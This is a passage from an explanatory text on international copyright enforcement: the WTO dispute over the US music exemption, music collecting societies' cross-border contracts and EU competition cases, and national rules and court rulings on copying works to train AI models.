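The European Communities, as the EU was known in the WTO, held consultations with the United States in March 1999. A panel issued its report, WTO's *United States* (2000), in June 2000. The United States relied on the three-step test. Berne applies that test only to the right of reproduction, but Article 13 of TRIPS extends it to a copyright owner's other exclusive rights, including the right to perform music in public. The panel required an exception to pass all three steps to be lawful.

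- **Certain special cases.** A law must define the exception clearly and keep it narrow, both in the uses it covers and in the number of people who benefit. The panel did not require the government to have a good policy reason.
- **No conflict with normal exploitation.** An exception fails if the free uses compete with the ways in which owners ordinarily earn money from that right and deprive them of significant income. The panel considered markets that owners could plausibly develop as well as those they already had.
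- **No unreasonable prejudice to the owner's legitimate interests.** Every exception costs owners something. The loss becomes unreasonable if the exception causes, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income.

Subparagraph (B) failed all three steps. About 70 percent of American restaurants, 73 percent of bars and 45 percent of shops were small enough to qualify whatever equipment they used, so the panel did not consider the exemption a special case. Subparagraph (A) passed because the panel understood that after 1998 it covered only music from operas, musicals and similar works, and owners earned almost nothing from licensing that music to small businesses.

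The panel's reading of the second step is hard to satisfy because new technology can create a market that did not exist when a legislature wrote the exception. It also depends on evidence about who would pay for what, which a later panel could weigh differently. One panel's reasoning does not bind WTO members in a later case, although later panels usually take it into account.

### The price of not complying

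The United States said it would comply and had until July 2001, later extended to the end of that year, but Congress did not change the law. Both sides then asked arbitrators to calculate how much the exemption cost European copyright owners. In WTO's *United States* (2001), the arbitrators started with all the royalties that American collecting societies paid to Europeans. They narrowed this sum to the share from bars, restaurants and shops, then to the share for radio and television music, and then to the share from businesses that were now exempt.

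Suppose, using invented figures, that Europeans received 40 million dollars a year and that bars and similar businesses paid a fifth of it. Half of that fifth was for radio and television, and 30 percent of the radio and television money came from businesses that are now exempt. The annual loss is then 40 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.2 million dollars. The actual award was 1.1 million dollars a year.

The arbitrators had poor evidence. They asked the two largest American collecting societies, ASCAP and BMI, for information. ASCAP answered late. BMI wanted its lawyers to check any public document for confidential information, but the arbitrators refused because this could have meant showing BMI the award before publication. They used neither society's figures. A treaty body that has to estimate harm in money may depend on information from companies it cannot compel to cooperate, and in AI disputes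 those companies would often be the developers.

In January 2002 the European Communities asked for permission to retaliate. The United States objected to the details, which led to another arbitration, but the two sides suspended it while they negotiated. In 2003 they announced a temporary settlement, described in the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*. The United States paid $3.3 million, three years of the award, into a fund for the general benefit of music copyright owners, including campaigns against piracy. The arrangement ended in December 2004.

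The exemption is still in force. At the same annual rate, the United States would owe about 24 million dollars for the 22 years since then, before interest. American diplomats still file regular reports on the case, which had reached addendum 247 by July 2026. The EU replied that month that it would like to settle the matter "as soon as possible", according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

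WTO sanctions did little here because their size depends only on the complaining country's loss. The EU can withdraw benefits worth only the royalties that Europeans lose through the exemption. American songwriters bear most of the remaining loss and cannot complain to the WTO. Congress would have to make restaurant and shop owners pay all the royalties the exemption saves them, just to avoid a penalty of $1.1 million, which is trivial in transatlantic trade. The EU also has little reason to start a quarrel over such a sum.

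### Appeals that nobody can hear

The WTO's enforcement has weakened since then. A losing government can appeal a panel's ruling to the seven-seat Appellate Body, and the ruling is not binding until the appeal ends. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, arguing that the Body created obligations that members never accepted. According to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, guaranteed, binding appeals ended on 11 December 2019.

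On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, to begin filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such attempt, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Because the Appellate Body has no members, a government that loses before a panel can avoid a binding result by appealing. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026, after losing a case about its tax credits.

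Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. The EU and China take part, and in July 2025 arbitrators decided a patent dispute between them. The United States does not take part, so if the EU brought a new copyright case against it, for example over copying for AI training, the United States could block a binding ruling. The power to block rulings does not explain the stalemate over Section 110(5), because neither side appealed in 2000 and that ruling has been binding ever since.

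### More protection or more uniformity?

Supporters of TRIPS often justified it as harmonization, which would lower costs for companies that trade across borders. Rajec argues that exporting countries mainly wanted more protection and gave up uniformity whenever the two conflicted. The length of copyright is a good test of this argument because it is easy to compare, and a difference makes a work free to use in one country while it is still protected in another.

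TRIPS set the minimum copyright term for all WTO members at the author's life plus fifty years. But the EU moved to life plus seventy during the TRIPS talks, and the United States followed. Both asked their trading partners to adopt the longer term. Turkey did so in 1995 under an agreement with the EU, and later agreements with the United States required Australia, South Korea and Canada to adopt it. When Rajec wrote, China, South Africa, Malaysia and Kenya still had the shorter term, so the world's copyright laws had split into two main groups.

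Patents show the same pattern. TRIPS set a minimum patent term of twenty years from filing, but newer trade agreements also require countries to extend patents to make up for official delays. Each country calculates the delay in its own way, so identical patents can expire on different dates. TRIPS members also declined to agree on whether a patent owner can block imports of goods it has sold abroad. A common rule allowing such imports would have removed a trade barrier but reduced the owner's control.

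Rajec attributes all this partly to how the treaties work. They set minimum levels of protection but no maximums, so a country can exceed the standard without giving a reason, while any exception has to pass something like the three-step test. An example with ten countries shows how a minimum affects both the level of protection and its uniformity.

| Years of protection after the author's death | Average | Gap between longest and shortest |
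|---|---|---|
| Four countries at 25, six at 50 | 40 | 25 |
| A treaty sets a minimum of 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Six countries then move to 70 | 62 | 20 |
| The other four follow | 70 | 0 |

The average copyright term rises at every step, as Rajec's argument predicts, while the gap between countries closes, reopens and closes again. Whether the treaties harmonized the law therefore depends partly on when one measures the gap. Rajec accepts that intellectual property laws are more alike now than at any time in five centuries. If the remaining countries also adopt seventy years, the split will have been temporary, although the new standard will be longer than the one they accepted in 1994. The evidence is stronger about what exporters wanted than about whether laws became more alike.

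The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 is a partial counterexample. It requires members to make copyright exceptions for blind and visually impaired readers, and it lets approved organizations send accessible copies across borders. A charity in one Spanish-speaking country can now record a novel and share it with charities in four others, which might previously have had to make their own recordings. The United States already had an exception for accessible copies, but in 2018 Congress amended the law so that organizations could also import and export them.

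More than a hundred countries have ratified the treaty, without the threats that accompanied TRIPS. Rajec replies that it was a fairly small concession, much smaller than a twenty-year change in the copyright term. That seems right, since publishers had sold few books in these formats and many rich countries already had similar exceptions. The treaty still shows that governments can agree on minimum levels of access as well as protection. Exceptions for schools or libraries would cost publishers more, and no comparable treaty covers them.

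### How much trade pressure explains

Much of Berne's recent growth came after trade negotiators took up copyright. The membership totals exaggerate the effect, since some of the new members, such as Croatia and Slovenia, had been parts of countries that already belonged. Individual cases are more informative. In January 1992, China agreed to join Berne in a settlement that averted American trade sanctions, and it joined that October.

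The evidence from Australia is even clearer. In 2000, a government review found too little evidence that a longer copyright term would benefit the country, and the government decided against extending the term. Four years later, Australia accepted the longer term in its trade agreement with the United States. Since the government had recently rejected the idea on its merits, the trade agreement is the most plausible reason for the change.

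The United States itself faced no comparable threat when it joined Berne. It joined because it wanted better protection for its exports. The European members had also built most of the Convention's rules without sanctions before 1971, at a time when they traded books with one another and had similar laws.

Trade pressure therefore seems to explain much of why importing countries adopted strong copyright so quickly after the 1980s, and most of why some went beyond Berne's minimum. It worked when the country under pressure needed access to the other's market and the demand came with a large reward or penalty. Even a binding ruling has not made the United States comply in a dispute about 1.1 million dollars a year.

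## Collecting societies and their contracts with one another

By the end of the nineteenth century, treaties gave songwriters rights in many foreign countries, but those rights did not bring in money by themselves. A composer in Rio de Janeiro cannot visit every pub, radio station and concert hall in Britain to ask for payment. Authors solved this problem privately by setting up organizations that license music on behalf of many authors. These organizations then signed contracts with their counterparts abroad.

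### A café in Paris

In 1847 the composer Ernest Bourget heard musicians playing his songs at Les Ambassadeurs, a Paris café. The café charged him for dinner but paid him nothing for the music. Bourget sued the owner together with a lyricist and a publisher, and they won. Appeal rulings in 1848 and 1849 confirmed that authors could demand payment whenever someone performed their work in public, as CISAC's *The History of Collective Management* (2020) recounts.

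French songwriters now had claims against every café, but few could afford to pursue them all. Authors, composers and publishers therefore founded SACEM, the first collecting society for music, which a Paris notary registered on 31 January 1851. Sacem Luxembourg's *Our Mission* gives its purpose as the "mutual protection" of its members in dealing with venues and entertainment producers. SACEM could operate 35 years before the Berne Convention because French courts had already recognized the right it licensed.

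Collective licensing greatly reduces the number of agreements needed. Suppose ten countries each have 10,000 songwriters and 1,000 venues, and every venue wants permission to play every song. If songwriters and venues dealt with each other directly, they would need a billion licences (100,000 songwriters times 10,000 venues). With one society in each country, every songwriter joins the local society, every venue buys a single licence from it, and the ten societies sign 45 contracts with one another, for a total of 110,045 agreements.

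Societies followed in Germany in 1903 and in Britain in 1914. In 1926 they formed an international confederation, CISAC. It now has 228 member societies in 111 countries and territories, mostly for music but also for film, theatre, literature and visual art. CISAC cannot make laws and does not license music.

### A standard contract

CISAC's main contribution was a model for reciprocal representation agreements, the contracts by which two societies license each other's works in their own territories. According to the General Court (2013), the EU court that later heard a case about these contracts, the first version dates from 1936 and is non-binding. Two societies fill in the details, including the territory each one covers, and sign. For example, the British society can then license Brazilian songs in Britain, and vice versa.

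Under the model contract, each society must also treat the other's authors like its own members when it sets fees and shares out money. This is national treatment by private contract. The two societies do not have to charge similar fees, so a song can earn much less when played on Brazilian radio than on British radio.

The societies also needed a common way to identify songs and people. A radio log may list only a title and a performer, and many songs share a title. Each registered song therefore has an ISWC code, and each writer or publisher has an IPI number. A society can use these to look up who owns what share of a song and which society represents each owner. CISAC connects the societies' records through a system called CIS-Net, and the first stage of its replacement is now in use, according to CISAC (2026).

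A bilateral network needs many contracts, as Prussia found with its copyright treaties, but a standard text makes each one easier to negotiate. The network also works when it is incomplete, so a new society can start with the countries where its members earn the most. SCAPR, the parallel organization for performers' societies, reports that its 69 members have 856 representation agreements (SCAPR, 2026). Connecting every pair would take 2,346, so if each agreement links two societies, they have signed about 36 percent of the possible total.

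### One song and two sets of deductions

Suppose British radio stations play a Brazilian song. The songwriter belongs to UBC, one of eight Brazilian music societies in CISAC's membership list. UBC recently paid out more than a billion reais in a year for the first time, according to Pacilio (2026), in *Direitos autorais batem recorde no Brasil*. The stations pay the British society, PRS for Music, for a blanket licence, which covers all the songs it represents. PRS uses the stations' playlists to work out each song's share of the money.

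The rates below are illustrative and do not come from either society's accounts.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| The British society collects for the song | 100.00 |
| It deducts 12% for administration | −12.00 |
| It deducts a 5% cultural levy | −5.00 |
| It sends to Brazil | 83.00 |
| The Brazilian society deducts 10% of what it receives | −8.30 |
| The songwriter and publisher receive | 74.70 |

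If the first society deducts shares *a* for administration and *c* for culture, and the second deducts *b*, the author's side receives 100(1 − *a* − *c*)(1 − *b*) of every 100 collected. Losing a quarter of the money this way is usually still cheaper than running an office abroad. If all Brazilian songs together earned £500,000 a year in Britain, the British society's administration would cost £60,000 at a rate of 12%. A Brazilian office in London with a few inspectors and a lawyer could easily cost £300,000.

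The cultural levy is harder to justify to a foreign author. It pays for things like pensions, festivals and grants, which mostly benefit the collecting society's own members. The model contract has traditionally allowed a levy of up to 10 percent. Suppose both societies take the full 10 percent, and British songs earn 400 in Brazil while Brazilian songs earn 100 in Britain. The Brazilian society then keeps 40 of British authors' money, and the British society keeps 10 of Brazilian authors' money. The clause is the same for both sides but favours the country that imports more music, which may have made the network more attractive to importers.

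### How much money crosses borders

*CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that CISAC's members collected about 15.5 billion euros in 2025, 11.3 percent more than the year before. About 52 percent of the growth came from counting a new American member, The Mechanical Licensing Collective, for the first time. Without this addition, collections would have grown by about 5.4 percent.

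These totals exclude payments between societies, which CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025) leaves out to avoid counting the same royalty twice. For performers, SCAPR reports that its members collected 1.056 billion euros in 2025 and exchanged 215 million, about a fifth of that.

The share can be much higher for a country with popular music and a large society. Sacem's *2025 Results* (2026) lists 845 million euros collected from abroad and 859 million in France. However, Sacem attributes much of its foreign growth to digital platforms, and it probably licenses some of them directly, so the 845 million likely overstates what other societies sent.

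The network pays authors wherever their music earns money, but it does not equalize the amounts that countries collect. In 2024 Western Europe collected about half of the world total, and Africa collected 90 million euros, or 0.6 percent.

### Why the societies kept their promises

No international body supervises these contracts. A society that underpays a foreign partner could be sued, but it also has a commercial reason to pay what it owes. If the British society cancelled its contract with the Brazilian one, the Brazilian society could no longer offer radio stations a licence that covered British songs. Stations would have to get permission for those songs elsewhere, and a licence without most foreign hits would be worth much less to them.

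This gives an importing country's collecting society an incentive that its government lacked in the nineteenth-century treaty negotiations. A government that refused a treaty kept its country's cheap reprints, but a Brazilian society gains nothing from losing British songs as long as Brazilian law protects them. If the law didn't protect them, stations could play the songs without a licence, and the British society's withdrawal of them would have no effect. The private contracts therefore depended on the Berne Convention and national copyright laws to make the threat of withdrawal credible.

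The contracts also relied on trust, because a society in Rio cannot easily tell whether a London society has missed a third of the performances of its songs. Societies are still working on this problem. Canada's SOCAN recently joined One Arena, a network started by European societies to make concert royalties more transparent across borders (Schlinger, 2026, *Kanadas SOCAN tritt europäischem Netzwerk der Verwertungsgesellschaft bei*).

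### A monopoly in every territory

The same contracts gave each society great power over its customers. Until May 1996, under the model contract, each society had the exclusive right to represent the other's songs in its own territory. Until June 2004, the contract also barred societies, except under certain conditions, from accepting an author who belonged to another society or came from a country where another society operated. Bars and radio stations that disliked the local society's prices therefore had nowhere else to get a licence for these songs, and authors who were unhappy with the society had few alternatives.

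This arrangement was easier to defend when societies had to send inspectors to bars. The European Court of Justice considered it in 1989, after French discotheques complained that they could not buy cheaper licences from societies abroad. The court said that exclusive contracts could break competition law. But it said that a refusal by every society to license foreign discotheques would not prove that they had agreed to refuse, because each would have needed its own system of inspection in France.

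Satellite and internet broadcasting weakened this defence. One satellite signal could reach a dozen countries, and a society could monitor an internet station from anywhere. In 1987 the societies adopted the Sydney Agreement, under which the society in the country where a signal was sent up to the satellite could license the broadcast for the whole area it reached. In some cases that society first had to consult the other societies or get their consent. An EU directive of 1993 made this arrangement unnecessary inside Europe by treating a satellite broadcast as taking place only in the country where it originated.

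Societies tried something similar for the internet in the Santiago Agreement of 2000. Each participating society could sell a licence that covered the songs and territories of all the participating societies, but only to customers based in its own country. A German internet station, for example, could buy one licence for all these countries, but only from the German society.

The European Commission objected to this last condition because it left each customer with only one possible seller. The societies let the agreement expire at the end of 2004 and went back to licensing one country at a time. An internet station that broadcast to ten countries then needed a licence from the monopoly society in each country, instead of a single licence covering all ten.

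| Arrangement for an internet station | Who can sell the licence | What it covers | Licences for ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| National limits | The society in each country where people listen | All songs, one country | 10 |
| Santiago Agreement | The society in the station's home country | All songs, all participating countries | 1 |
| What the Commission wanted | Several competing societies | All songs, many countries | 1 |

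### The Commission's case and its defeat

Two broadcasters complained to the Commission. RTL did so in 2000, after one society refused to sell it a licence for the whole European Community, and Music Choice Europe did so in 2003. In July 2008 the Commission decided that 24 European societies had broken competition law, though it did not fine them. The decision covered only internet, satellite and cable broadcasting. It named three violations:

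- All 24 had used the restrictions on which authors a society could accept.
- Seventeen had given each other exclusive rights.
- All 24 had coordinated so that every contract limited licences to one country.

CISAC challenged only the third finding. The Commission argued that societies differed so much in cost and efficiency that they would not all have chosen national limits independently. It did not argue that a national limit was unlawful by itself, since a society might have good reasons to choose a local partner. It also cited the societies' meetings at CISAC, the Santiago Agreement and the earlier exclusivity clause. The Commission thought coordination was likely because the societies depended on one another, and a society that acted differently from the others on internet licensing could face retaliation over concerts and radio.

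On 12 April 2013 the General Court annulled this finding for lack of proof. The societies had legitimate reasons to meet, and the model contract left the territory blank. Returning to the old limits when the Santiago Agreement expired could simply have been the obvious choice while the societies looked for another solution.

The court was particularly interested in who would look for unlicensed users. Suppose the French society spends 10 euros to find an internet station that should be paying 100 euros a year. If the station has to buy its licence from the French society, which keeps 15 percent for administration, it earns the society 15 euros, 5 more than the society spent. If the station can instead buy the same licence from a Dutch society that keeps only 8 percent, the French society loses its 10 euros. It would have little reason to keep looking, and authors everywhere could lose royalties.

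The Commission answered that societies could monitor licensed stations remotely and pay the local society for help. The judges replied that this did not explain how anyone would find unlicensed stations, or why the local society would help a competitor. The Commission had also offered examples of licences covering several countries, but the judges found that it had not analysed them well enough. It gave inconsistent accounts of whether one of them, a scheme for the Nordic and Baltic countries, covered the public performance of music.

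The judgment did not show that territorial monopolies were necessary or good for authors. It left the Commission's other two findings in place, and the court ruled on the evidence in the decision rather than on what societies could do with better technology. *The empire strikes back*, a commentary on the judgments, predicted that they would affect the collective licensing directive that the EU was then negotiating. That prediction was probably right, because competition law alone had failed to create Europe-wide licences.

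### More territory, fewer songs

The Commission had meanwhile tried another approach in a non-binding 2005 Recommendation, which said that authors and publishers should be free to choose any European society to license their online rights across the EU. The Commission wanted the societies to compete for authors and publishers, who would presumably choose the most efficient one.

Large publishers took up the offer, mainly for the right to copy English-language songs online. They controlled this right themselves for many British and American songs, whereas songwriters in continental Europe usually gave it to their society. In January 2006 the German and British societies, GEMA and PRS, set up a joint venture called CELAS to license one publisher's Anglo-American songs throughout Europe. Other publishers made similar arrangements.

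An online service could now get one licence for all of Europe instead of one for each country, but it covered only one publisher's songs. The service had to buy separate licences from the other publishers' representatives and from the national societies.

Songs with several writers made this worse. If a song has three writers with three publishers, a European service needs permission for all three shares. If the service has licences for 90 percent of all shares, and each share is licensed independently of the others, it holds all three shares for only 73 percent of such songs (0.9³). Two licensors could also bill it for the same share.

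The Recommendation gave publishers a choice and produced licences that covered many countries at once. Publishers with popular catalogues could negotiate good terms, but small societies risked losing the best-known songs from the licences they sold. Their remaining repertoire might be worth too little for a streaming service to negotiate over.

### The database nobody would pay for

Reliable ownership data became more important as the number of licensors grew. Societies, publishers and online services planned a Global Repertoire Database that would list every song once, with its owners and their representatives in each country. PRS for Music's *Global Repertoire Database makes strong progress with plans for 2013 well underway* describes a design phase that began in October 2012 and included agreeing on standards for documenting works, contracts between owners, and each society's authority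 to license.

By mid-2014 the project was in trouble. Music Week's *Global Repertoire Database* attributed this to "fierce disagreements over funding". On 20 June the music publishers' confederation, ICMP (2014), said that rumours of the database's death were premature, but admitted that societies had failed to agree. ICMP argued that the industry was already losing a lot of money by maintaining the same data many times over.

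The project collapsed a few weeks later. The participants had spent £8 million, and ASCAP, SOCAN, PRS, SACEM and the Italian and Spanish societies had withdrawn future funding, according to Music Ally's *PRS disappointed at Global Repertoire Database collapse* (2014). The £8 million is small compared with the 15.5 billion euros that CISAC's members collected in 2025, so cost alone does not explain the failure well.

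Competition probably contributed. After 2005, a society with good records could win publishers' business by paying them faster and more accurately than its rivals. A shared database would have removed that advantage. Music Ally reported that several rival projects were already under development. One regional alternative was ICE, a hub that PRS created with Sweden's STIM and that GEMA later joined. Complete Music Update reported that some people hoped such hubs would eventually merge into a global one, while others doubted it.

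Performers' societies share databases, run by SCAPR, that cover 1.3 million performers and 14 million recordings. These societies handle much less money, and they had less reason to fear that sharing data would help a competitor take their members. The comparison is rough because a performers' database is used to answer different questions from one that divides each song among writers and publishers. Still, it suggests that collecting societies can build common records when they are not competing over them.

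### Money without an owner

When a society or streaming service cannot match a song to its owners, it cannot pay them their royalties. The clearest figures come from the United States, where a 2018 law created The MLC to collect royalties from streaming services for copying songs. In February 2021 the services handed over about 424 million dollars in old royalties they had been unable to match. By September 2024 The MLC had paid out more than 150 million dollars of these "historical royalties", according to Creative Industries News (2024). That was roughly 35 percent of the original sum.

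Unmatched royalties harm some authors more than others. Publishers with large catalogues have staff who register songs and check payments, but a foreign songwriter whose name appears in three spellings may never learn that the money exists. If a society eventually divides unclaimed royalties by market share, the largest publishers receive most of them, which gives those publishers less reason to want the true owners found.

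Shared identifiers can also spread mistakes. If someone registers another person's song with one society, other societies may rely on that record and pay the wrong person. CISAC's 2025 report calls fraudulent registration one of the most serious threats to creators and says AI-generated content has increased the risk. CISAC has responded with common guidelines for checking who is registering a song and whether the claim is plausible. The societies therefore need some common supervision of their data, even though each enforces its own licences.

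### What the 2014 directive changed

The EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management turned many of the industry's private practices into legal duties. Member states had to put it into national law by April 2016. Authors may use any society in the EU for the rights and territories they choose, and may withdraw their rights with no more than six months' notice. Societies must publish annual accounts that show their deductions and their payments to other societies.

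A society must treat the foreign authors it represents under a reciprocal contract no worse than its own members. It may deduct its administration costs from their money, but it needs the other society's express consent for any other deduction, such as a cultural levy. Without that consent, the British society in the earlier payment example would send 88 to Brazil instead of 83, and the songwriter and publisher would receive 79.20. Britain adopted these rules before it left the EU and has kept most of them.

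The directive also sets deadlines for payment, but they are long. A society must pay its foreign partner within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, and a partner in the EU has another six months to pay the author. If a German society collects a fee for a French song in January 2026, the songwriter might not receive it until March 2028.

The directive tried to reduce the damage from splitting up repertoires in online music. A society that sells licences covering several countries must be able to identify the songs, the rights and their owners accurately in each country. If it already represents other societies' songs in such licences, it must also agree to represent the songs of any society that asks and does not sell these licences, and it must treat those songs like its own. This lets a small society get its members' songs into these licences without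 building the technology itself. If a society neither sells such licences nor arranges for another society to include its songs, its members can license those rights elsewhere.

The directive did not restore the single licence for all songs. A review for the Commission in 2021 found more licences covering many countries, mostly from a few large societies and joint hubs, but online services still had to combine several licences and deal with overlapping claims. The directive probably made small societies more secure, but it did not reverse the publishers' decision to license their songs separately. Its effects are also hard to separate from those of the growth of streaming, which gave everyone more reason to negotiate.

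National monopolies have survived where local inspection still matters. In February 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a Czech law that reserved the licensing of music in spa bedrooms to a single society, but warned that the society's fees could be an abuse if they were much higher than in other countries. In 2024 the same court ruled that Italy could not completely exclude commercial rights managers from other member states. Competition is therefore spreading, but faster for some uses than for others.

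### The laws behind the network

Collecting societies can make a right easier to use only if the law already grants it. Morocco already had a collecting society when a law that took effect in November 2023 gave authors a right to payment for photocopies of their works made by institutions. The society could not collect this money before the law changed. CISAC reports that the right brought in 3.8 million euros in 2024, its first year. Morocco's total collections rose by almost the same amount, to 11.8 million euros, although other royalties also rose and private-copying payments fell.

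Reciprocal contracts do not help where a country lacks the relevant right. Performers have no right to fees from American radio, for example, so there is no money to pass on. Similarly, licences for AI training, which Sweden's STIM has begun to offer, are worth most where the law requires developers to get permission.

Governments can also weaken a collecting society by changing who may compete with it. Argentina has begun to abolish its collecting societies' legal monopoly by decree. CISAC, which has an interest in defending its members, warns that this could destabilize them. Argentine collections had already fallen by 36 percent in 2024, but CISAC attributes the fall to economic conditions and distortions from changing price indices, so it is weak evidence of the effects of competition.

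Each society also kept part of every payment it collected for foreigners, which helped pay for its own offices and inspectors. Most regulatory cooperation has no such source of income. Organizations that test AI models could sign similar contracts to accept one another's results, but someone would have to pay for the tests, and national laws would have to give the results some effect.

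## Copyright rules for AI training

Training an AI model on books, songs or news articles requires copying them first. Countries disagree about when developers may do this without permission, and because copyright is territorial, which rules apply depends on where the copying takes place. A developer can train a model in a permissive country and sell it elsewhere, much as Paris publishers once printed English novels for readers across Europe.

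### Exceptions in four legal systems

Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work as far as necessary if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example and covers commercial developers. It does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. According to guidance that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs issued in 2024, a developer would need permission to copy a database that its owner sells for data analysis, or to train on one illustrator's pictures in order to reproduce their creative expression.

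Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial purposes. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it cannot get around a paywall. It also cannot use the copies for anything else. A publisher cannot remove this exception through its terms of use.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the copyright owner has reserved this right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organizations have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, calls the European opt-out balanced but argues that an unrestricted exception would bring larger economic gains. It acknowledges that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits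 for owners.

The United States has no specific exception for training. Courts apply fair use, a general defence with four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market.

| | Can a company train without permission? | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, unless it wants to reproduce the works' expression or would unreasonably harm the owner | Generally no |
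| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | No |
| EU | Yes, with lawful access | Yes, by opting out |
| United States | Only if the use is fair | Not if the use is fair |

National treatment works in Singapore as the Berne Convention intended. A French novelist has the same rights there as a Singaporean one, and neither can refuse to let their work be used for AI training.

### American judges and the market for books

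In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train its models on books, and could buy printed books and scan them. He did not excuse the company for downloading pirated books for a permanent library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books.

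The judges disagreed about what kind of harm counts. Chhabria thought training would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if it copies no sentences from the originals. Alsup rejected this argument and compared it to complaining that schools produce more writers by teaching children to write.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims, so no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in that case. The court-approved settlement concluded on 20 July 2026 and covered about 482,000 books at roughly 3,000 dollars each, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). That comes to about 1.45 billion dollars. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated files, many of them duplicates, but the settlement also left out books without a timely US copyright registration. Foreign authors can sue without registering, but they then generally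 cannot claim the fixed damages that made the case so expensive. Registration therefore still affected how much they received.

On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search tool using material from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

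Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the case should concern companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are very few ways to express the idea. The ruling probably matters most for developers whose product replaces the source they copied. A general chatbot trained on millions of novels is a harder case. The decision also binds federal courts in only a few eastern states.

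### The first European case

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It cited an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that when a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article. A Budapest court put four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training.

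On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, who had also advised the Court in *Kwantum*, recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that some of his views on such hypothetical questions were provisional. The judges have begun deliberating. If they follow his advice, their judgment could leave Europe's main question about training open.

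Szpunar attached two limits to the exception, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers cannot take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect an owner's opt-out, which can be an entry in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated programs should not access. Szpunar also accepted Google-Extended, a separate setting that Google offers.

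Opting out of training is easier for a publisher than keeping its articles out of chatbot answers. Google uses the same programs to collect pages for its search engine and for its chatbot's answers, so a publisher that blocks them may lose readers from search. Szpunar thought that publishers had a strong bargaining position because chatbots needed news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disagrees because a chatbot can replace one publisher with another, while a publisher cannot easily replace Google.

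The case also involves two rights with different rules for foreigners. Like Company relied on a press publishers' right that the EU gives only to publishers established in a member state, a restriction similar to the one on its database right. The training opt-out has no such condition, so an American newspaper can use it even though the United States offers European newspapers no equivalent.

### Whether a model contains copies

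A country can more easily apply its copyright law to training done abroad if the finished model itself contains copies of the works. Selling or running the model then infringes copyright in every country where the developer does so, regardless of where it was trained. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed about whether models contain such copies.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for the German collecting society GEMA against OpenAI. ChatGPT could produce the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the model had stored them. It held that the text and data mining exception allows copying for analysis but not this kind of memorization. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the court also expected providers to prevent further infringements, which could mean filters or retraining. Simmons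 & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026.

A week before that ruling, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that anyone had trained the image generator in Britain. It then relied on a rule against importing and distributing infringing copies, which is distantly related to the 1739 ban on foreign reprints. The judge rejected this claim because the model did not store any of Getty's pictures. Getty received permission to appeal that December.

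The Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company that generates music. The court compared Suno's model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song imperfectly. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) notes that this contradicts the London ruling. GEMA had used only the original lyrics, a style and the title as prompts, and obtained recognizable versions of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". SKW Schwarz reports that this took between four and 176 prompts per song. Needing as many as 176 prompts weakens the comparison with an MP3, which plays the same song every time, but the recognizable versions are still hard to explain unless the model had retained much of the melody.

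These rulings may be consistent with Szpunar's opinion, since a court could allow training in general and still hold a developer liable for the works that its model can reproduce. But such a rule would help few authors, because no one can extract passages of most training works from the model.

### A German ruling on copying in America

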